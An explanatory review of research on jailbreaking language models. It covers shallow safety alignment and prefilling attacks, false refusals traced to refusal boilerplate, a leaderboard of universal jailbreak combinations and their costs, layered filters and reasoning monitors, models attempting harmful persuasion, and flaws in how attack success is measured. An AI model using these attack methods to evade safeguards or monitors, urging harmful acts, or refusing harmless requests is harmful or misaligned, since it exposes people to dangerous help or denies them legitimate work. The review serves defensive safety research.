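Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested, so they could confirm their explanation only indirectly. Qi, Panda and colleagues used open models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, so they could compare a model before and after safety training.

The researchers took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers, one token at a time, to the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position k they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

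Dₖ = Σᵥ pₖ(v) log( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) )

Here pₖ(v) is the probability that the safety-trained version gives to token v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and qₖ(v) is the base version's probability for the same token in the same context. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two next tokens are possible, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to help. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal token a 95% probability at the first position and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.65. If the probabilities at the twentieth position are 6% for the safety-trained model and 5% for the base model, the divergence is about 0.001.

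For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer has begun, the safety-trained version continues it much as the base version would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Some fading of the divergence is expected, because longer text narrows down what can come next, so any two models tend to agree more. Earlier work had found the same fading in answers unrelated to safety. The divergence curve is therefore fairly weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also intervened directly on the opening tokens.

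Making the Llama and Gemma base models begin their answers with a stock refusal phrase reduced the share of harmful answers. Depending on the phrase, the share fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it changes little more than the opening of an answer.

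Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Starting a model's answer for it is called prefilling, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

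P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose that safety training lowers the first factor to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model will almost never give the answer when asked directly, so it will do well in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the model past the first token, the probability of the rest of the answer is still 0.9.

Further training can undo a change this narrow. Training the safe Llama model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers changed the training objective to keep the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original, and constrained later tokens only loosely, the rate rose to only 4.6%. This is good evidence that the opening tokens matter causally, at least in these models.

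### Why training would stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does not push the model to change more than how it opens its answers. People who write example answers don't start to help with a harmful request and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the grader to penalise.

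Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. In next-token training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, so the push is 0.98. A few words in, it might give the next word 0.99, so the push is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives every later token a probability close to 1, training on example answers and direct preference optimization both begin with almost no push on those tokens.

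The assumption of near-certainty is too strong for real text, as they acknowledge. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to about 0.5. The training push on later tokens is therefore also about 0.5, which is weaker than at the start but far from negligible. So the theory explains why training favours early tokens, but not why it would leave later ones almost untouched.

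### The original repair

If the training data lacks answers that recover from a bad start, the obvious remedy is to write some. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, by minimising

α × E[ −log π(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

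E is an average over examples. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless questions x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that the model stays useful. The weight α was 0.2.

Nobody outside Meta had the full training procedure for Llama 2, so the researchers applied this to the finished chat model. The table gives the model's attack success rates before and after.

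| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
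| Changed sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model lost little usefulness: its win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The improvement on prefilling is the least surprising, because the new training examples closely resemble that attack. The results for optimised text and unusual sampling settings matter more, because the training included neither, yet both attacks became much less effective. One change to the training reduced several kinds of failure, as one would expect if they shared a cause. But optimised text still succeeded nearly one time in five, and Qi and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to the new training.

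Shallow alignment is structural in a modest sense, because the training procedure produces it. A critic could object that it was only a gap in the training data, since 256 examples largely fix it. The best reply is that neither human writers nor the model's own sampling would normally produce these examples, so collecting more data in the usual way wouldn't fill the gap.

Shallow alignment explains why a model keeps helping once it has started, but it doesn't explain why the model starts. Many jailbreaks change only the request, and the model begins by complying even though nobody has forced the opening of its answer. Mismatched generalisation is one possible explanation for why it doesn't refuse.

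### What refusal boilerplate teaches a model

The stock opening of a refusal may also affect which requests a model refuses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each answer in a safety dataset into a stock sentence declining the request and the reasons for declining. They trained base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, varying only the form of the safety answers.

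The main test was for false refusal, where a model declines a harmless question, such as how to shoot a good photo, because it sounds dangerous. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives two figures because each kind of request came from two test sets.

| Form of the safety answers in training | Harmless but alarming questions answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
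| Refusal sentence at the end | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Refusal sentence in 15 different wordings, then reasons | 55%, 55% | 2%, 2% |
| Fixed friendly greeting, then reasons | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |
| Reasons only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |

Keeping only the reasons greatly reduced false refusals. Safety may have declined slightly. For Mistral 7B, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 1% and 0% to 4% and 6%. The friendly greeting produced nearly as many false refusals as the boilerplate did, even though it contains no refusal. A fixed opening therefore seems to cause many of the false refusals whatever it says, perhaps because the model can learn to associate it with alarming words without using the rest of the request.

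To test this, Kim and Kim chose the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot" and trained one model for each word, all on the same requests. In each model's training data, only the roughly 51 answers to requests containing its word included the boilerplate refusal sentence. The other answers gave reasons alone. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. The "shoot" model answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone, and its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed.

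The effect is less clear for "money". The model with boilerplate on that word went from answering 60% of the "money" questions to 36%, but the four models with boilerplate on other words also dropped to 42%, so most of the fall was unrelated to the keyword. With 50 questions per word, some of the smaller differences are only three to five answers.

These results concern models that refuse too much. Kim and Kim's data don't support the further inference that a model which relies on alarming words will also miss harmful requests that avoid them. On four sets of jailbreak-style requests, the Llama model trained on reasons alone gave harmful help 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for the one trained with the boilerplate. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%. The study shows that the form of the training answers can tie refusal to surface cues, but not that removing the boilerplate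 makes jailbreaks harder.

### Whether newer models are still shallow

Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B were small even in 2024, and developers have had time to act on the findings. Later tests suggest that the weakness persists in newer models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that starting a reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal from nearly 100% to below 10% in a range of open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that stopped giving the harmful answer without using one would count as a failure. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found the weakness in all 50 recent models tested, and larger models were generally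 no safer.

A model can get better at resisting misuse overall and still have this weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but did slightly worse in some tests with prefilled answers.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning models become safer by writing out their thinking before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider. They studied four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters. Given a model's internal state at the first token of its thinking, a simple classifier could predict with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. Turning thinking on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

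Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision isn't necessarily a bad one, because many requests are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. Their finding also differs from shallow alignment, because the first token itself predicted almost nothing, while the signal in the internal state rose sharply as the model finished reading the prompt. Much of the outcome may therefore depend on how the model reads the request, and training it to recover later in the answer wouldn't directly change that.

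Another objection is that safety training is shallow only because of the training method used. Differences between models support this. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that an internal signal of refusal dropped abruptly just before the answer began in poorly aligned reasoning models, but dropped little or not at all in Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in a staged order had a deeper effect. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, ordinary training lowered the log-probability of each token by an average of 3.3, while staged training lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, ordinary training made the typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than before safety training, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely. Ordinary training therefore also had some effect beyond the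 opening of the answer.

Other developers of training methods are still working on the problem. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a change that lasts throughout the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the change early but moves it to an explicit assessment of the request.

Depth may be the wrong goal, however. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with the 2024 repair. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. The unrepaired model almost never refused, so the repair helped a great deal, but it still failed in roughly half the cases. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal can make the rest of the answer harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. To resist this, a model has to be able to stop at any point, not just later than before. The models' internal activations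 may already contain the information needed to do so, since Zhang and colleagues could still detect the harm in them while the models continued the answer.

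## The view that developers have left fixable gaps

A model with shallow safety training can still be part of a safe product if another safeguard catches its harmful answers. FAR.AI argues that the necessary defences already exist, and that the failures it found persist because some developers haven't installed them. Its main evidence is a July 2026 test of four companies' flagship models, in which the testers easily jailbroke two models but failed to jailbreak the other two.

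### How the leaderboard study worked

Timm and colleagues started from 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a story. The rest strengthen an attack: 21 add context such as a false claim of authority, 17 transform the content (by encoding it, for example), and 6 are follow-up messages. The team wrote its own versions because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate online.

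The techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways, so the team tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and another 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses).

The 360 harmful requests were split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information without giving a purpose, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never helped, even when the team repeated each request ten times. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

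Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested them in three stages. In each domain, a combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Combinations that passed all three stages counted as universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found by random search |
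|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

77% of the expert's combinations were universal for Grok in at least one domain, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. Expert and random attacks did best in much the same places, which suggests the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently.

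The automated judge probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, it wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These misses are unlikely to explain the zero counts, since the human labellers found no successful jailbreaks among 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: what the team spent on random combinations for a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of Grok's 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one:

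cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy

The imagined attacker tries each combination of techniques on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Each remaining combination gets 103 attempts in total, enough to be fairly confident that it clears the 75% threshold. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations use entirely different techniques, and grows as they share more techniques.

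Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of candidates survive the first check, and one in 50 is universal. If the first check takes 8 attempts and each survivor gets 95 more, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate. Testing 50 candidates then takes about 638 attempts and costs $12.75, or about $38 with a redundancy factor of 3. With the same redundancy, an attacker who skipped the first check and made all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay $309.

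A search that finds nothing requires a different calculation. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to try at least 333 on average. The team used this kind of reasoning to set its lower limit of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The limit is the same for both models because it depends on how much the team tested, not on how strong each model's safeguards are. It applies only to attackers who pick at random from this pool, and someone with a better method might pay far less.

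The $58 price for attacking Grok covers jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result by presenting $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain.

### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

Grok and Gemini both did much better in biology than in the other domains. This table shows the estimated cost of a first universal jailbreak and the share of requests without a jailbreak that the developer's service blocked before the model could answer. The shares are averages over the two kinds of request.

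| Domain | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | Over $14,200 | 99% | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

The study's best evidence for fixable gaps is that safeguards held in biology but were easily bypassed in four other domains. Each model has the same architecture and pretraining in every domain, so neither can explain the difference by itself. Both developers evidently knew how to build stronger safeguards and had used them for biology.

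Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gave two reasons for the difference between biology and chemistry in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The first was that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to get ready. The second was that it is easier to define which knowledge is dangerous in biology than in chemistry, where the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing and has many legitimate uses. The second reason makes the gap in chemistry look less like simple neglect.

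Blocking plain requests isn't the whole explanation either. Grok's service blocked 39% of the chemical requests, yet chemistry was its cheapest domain to break. OpenAI's service blocked only about 1% of the chemical requests and 8% of the explosives requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in either domain. Something else must have stopped the attacks, perhaps the model's own refusals or a filter on its output.

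The judge's errors may have made the models look more resistant to universal jailbreaks in biology than they were. The judge missed a third of the successful jailbreaks there, so a jailbreak that worked on every request might score only 67%, below the 75% bar. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because it would also put a perfect jailbreak below the bar in explosives, at 73%. The judge missed 27% of the successes in that domain, and the search still found universal jailbreaks.

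### The case that security is a choice

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A product may still be insecure if it meets the standard, but if it fails, it is open to attacks that competitors already block. FAR.AI concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

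Some developers seem to leave known weaknesses unfixed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Gleave recalled reporting serious universal jailbreaks to one developer, who replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as an emergency.

"Choice" makes the work sound easier than it is, though. Timm and colleagues themselves attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated improvement. FAR.AI was also less confident in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), where it described many of the problems it had found as having "no technical solutions" yet. The newsletter covered a wider range of problems, including attackers who retrain a model to remove its refusals, so the two statements don't strictly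 conflict. The claim about choice is most convincing when applied to companies that host their own models and face attackers who can only send prompts.

### A gap that closed and reopened

In an earlier FAR.AI test, models failed without being jailbroken. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, told models to persuade a user of a statement and recorded whether they tried. GPT-4o played the user, who began by doubting or rejecting the statement, and another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics fell into six groups of 100, from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as torture and human trafficking.

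GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics. When the researchers asked it to help carry out the same acts, it refused every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the user on about 30% of these topics, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused.

The result for GPT-4o doesn't depend much on the judge. With GPT-4o as the user, its attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65% across five judge models. Agreement with human labels was weaker, at 77% on the harmful topics, but the researchers left out plain refusals because those were too easy to label.

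This looks like a gap in what the training covered. GPT-4o had learned to refuse to help with these acts, but not to refuse to urge other people to commit them. FAR.AI told the developers about the problem, and newer versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT and Claude Opus attempted harmful persuasion much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases.

The improvement didn't last at Google. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), by the same team, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro did so on about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one, compared with a reported 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can evidently close this gap, since two of them did, but a repair to one model may not carry over to its successor.

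### Several layers of defence

Besides refusal training and filters on input and output, a developer can filter the model's reasoning. These filters can be classifiers, models that score text for harm. Some developers also apply small classifiers called probes to the model's internal activations, and look for suspicious accounts afterwards.

A single attack has to get past every layer to succeed. Suppose the model wrongly helps on 10% of attempts, and the input and output filters each miss 10%. If these errors are independent, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if 5% of attempts use an encoding that defeats all three, at least 50 in 1,000 succeed. Adding a layer therefore helps most when it fails on different attacks from the others.

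A model's reasoning is worth monitoring because it can reveal a harmful task that filters miss. An encoded request may get past a small input filter, and an attacker who also asks for an encoded answer may get that answer past the output filter. Gleave said that FAR.AI can usually jailbreak a model but finds it very hard to keep the model from mentioning the harmful task while it reasons. With only one layer of defence, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the conversation and the reasoning. Gleave was more cautious about relying on probes, because defences that read the same activations can fail together.

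Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues think this early start explains the strength of the two companies' current safeguards. That is plausible, but they tested complete products without switching the classifiers off, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how much the classifiers contributed.

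The UK government's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who heads the institute's red team, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The experts still broke every system they tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the improvement applies to the best-defended models and only to certain kinds of harmful request.

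Davies also found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Models don't automatically become more secure as they become more capable, and Davies credits engineering effort for the gains in security. This supports FAR.AI's view, because if effort produces the gains, developers who invested more in safeguards should have safer products.

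### The dispute over patching

Someone who believes the cause is structural can accept these results but argue that they describe products rather than models. Anthropic's service blocked all the plain harmful requests before Fable 5 could answer, so the test provides very little evidence of what Fable 5 would do without that protection. Other rankings have a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety filters.

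The difference matters in practice when a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then run it without any filters. Gleave said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. FAR.AI has left such models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them.

Testing a fixed list of techniques also reveals little about how a model handles new ones, so a model with a clean leaderboard result may still have serious weaknesses. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting the prompt based on the target's responses, because they cost too much to run at the scale of the test. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well against the strongest models. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended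 systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack.

Those who favour a structural explanation can also argue that if something in the way developers build models keeps producing failures, one would expect each round of repairs to leave more to find. FAR.AI bypassed all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards before the model's release, and OpenAI fixed that weakness. Yet The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the AI Security Institute had needed only about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

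But one would expect the same if developers were closing a great many gaps one at a time. The effort needed to find the next jailbreak is more informative. If patches only blocked individual wordings, experts should find the next jailbreak about as quickly as the last. The 42-fold increase in search time is hard to reconcile with that. The increase doesn't rule out a structural cause inside the model, however, because better filters could be containing failures the model still has.

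This concession does not defeat FAR.AI's argument, which is about whether an attacker gets harmful help from a product. The concession matters more for explaining why the model itself fails.

On new attacks, Gleave argues that language models are easier to defend than the systems researchers used to study. An attacker can fool an image classifier with changes too small for a person to notice. Getting detailed help from a language model is harder, because the model has to understand the harmful task and keep working on it for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. Gleave spent most of a decade of work on adversarial attacks arguing that attackers had the advantage, but now thinks defenders have it for this problem. This is a reason to expect further progress, though the successful adaptive attacks show that today's monitors still miss some attacks.

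Gleave is less optimistic about requests that have legitimate uses. A developer can block a wide range of biology questions with fairly little loss, although Fable 5 sent even Gleave's harmless question about how sake ferments to an older model. Blocking so broadly is much harder in cybersecurity, because malicious software can resemble ordinary systems programming and coding tools bring in much of the revenue. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the leaderboard's cyber attacks, but Timm and colleagues didn't measure how many harmless programming requests the same safeguards would block.

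## The view that many reported failures come from the tests

The arguments so far mostly assume that published failure rates are accurate. Critics of the tests reply that many reported failures are evaluation artefacts, meaning that they result from the test's design or scoring. Apparent safety can also be an artefact, so better tests might find either fewer failures or more.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would not show which drug is better. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure the quantity it stands for. A trial that followed both groups for three years would still mislead if it lost track of the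 patients who died.

### Few requests in many versions

A test with thousands of prompts may contain only a few dozen distinct requests, because researchers expand a small set with jailbreaks, translations or repeated runs. In the extreme case, the whole result depends on one published prompt. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, collected 47,880 responses from 399 original prompts, 199 of them harmful. They point out that responses to versions of one prompt are correlated, so treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

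A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much difference this makes. If a test has k requests in m versions each, it is worth about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two versions of the same request. It is 0 if one outcome reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if all versions of a request succeed or fail together.

With an invented ρ of 0.5, 100 variants of a single request are equivalent to 100 / 50.5, or about two independent tests. With a ρ of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine, and adding more variants could not raise that above ten. If a test uses ten requests in 100 variants each and half of the attempts succeed, treating them as 1,000 independent tests gives a success rate of 50%, give or take 3 percentage points. With a ρ of 0.5, the correct margin is about 22 points.

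The same problem affects repeated runs. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. In runs where the model wrote that it suspected a safety test, it refused 79.8% of the time, with a margin of error of ±1.4 points if every run is treated as independent. Their prompt-by-prompt analysis put compliance in these runs at 25.2%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 35.0%. That interval is more than six times as wide as the one for independent runs, and only more prompts would narrow it much.

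Tests can also include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 supposedly harmful requests, and the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of these without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that some were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Some of the compliance may therefore not have been a failure.

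Even properly harmful prompts may be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) examined how well OpenAI's tests had forecast changes between GPT-5 models. One kind of test used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of banned content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Having the new model write the next reply in randomly chosen past conversations predicted the direction 92% of the time.

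This is a serious problem for anyone who uses hard prompts to predict everyday failures. It matters less for jailbreaks, because determined attackers are presumably rare in ordinary traffic and testing what they can achieve requires difficult prompts.

### How many tries

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

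1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try (p) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

High failure rates measured over many tries are legitimate, because real attackers can try again. Comparing them with rates for a single try is misleading.

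Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. The study reported that its own method succeeded 89% of the time on Llama 2 13B chat, compared with 31% for an older attack that adds optimised text to the request. The new method drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack got one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per answer would produce at least one success in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is stronger.

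Huang and colleagues had also concluded that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova's team checked this on two Llama 2 models by drawing 49 answers to each request under every setting. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

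An invented example shows how both can be true. Under one setting, a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, so its rate is 20% after either one try or 49. Under another setting, the model has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try, so its rate is 20% after one try but nearly 100% after 49. In the experiment, higher temperatures gave more requests some chance of success and lowered the chance for many others, so the average barely changed.

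Repeating a request can work about as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues put Chu's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, unaltered and at a high temperature. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The 83% figure has its own weaknesses, because some of the requests were harmless and the two studies used different judges. But we learn little about the model from a new jailbreak that can't beat plain repetition.

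Counting many attempts can also hide progress. If a developer cuts the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63.4% to 9.5%. In 5,000 attempts, it is above 99% for both versions. Someone who saw only the 5,000-attempt results would miss the improvement and say that the failure had persisted.

### Judges that miscount

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the measured rate depends on both:

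expected measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, t is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

Using the same judge for two models doesn't make the comparison fair. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge detects 76% of real successes with a 16% false-positive rate on the first model, and 90% with a 30% false-positive rate on the second.

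They also found a real case in a paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024). A rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reverses the order. At least one of the judges must have ranked the models wrongly, but the rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

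*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of judges discussed here. The researchers used five attacks on four open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. One of the attacks was to ask directly many times. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, flagged answers as harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four other judges.

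The paper describes 1,437 of the labelled answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%. These are the wrong way round, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that each level of the scale had fewer answers than the one before. If so, the three harmful levels can hold at most three-fifths of the total, which rules out 78%. The people who labelled the flagged answers therefore judged only about a fifth of them harmful.

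The researchers tested the four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them reached the same wrong verdict.

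These results don't show that judges do no better than chance in an ordinary test, because one automatic judge had already marked every answer in the audit as harmful. The sample therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. The labels also have limits. Most came from hired labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz, and they rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Some of the 1,437 answers may therefore contain no real help.

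The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful. A hypothetical attack that seems to work on 90% of requests, scored by a judge with 20% precision, would have a corrected rate of 18%. Several attacks looked much weaker after this correction. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, fell from the highest success rate to the lowest.

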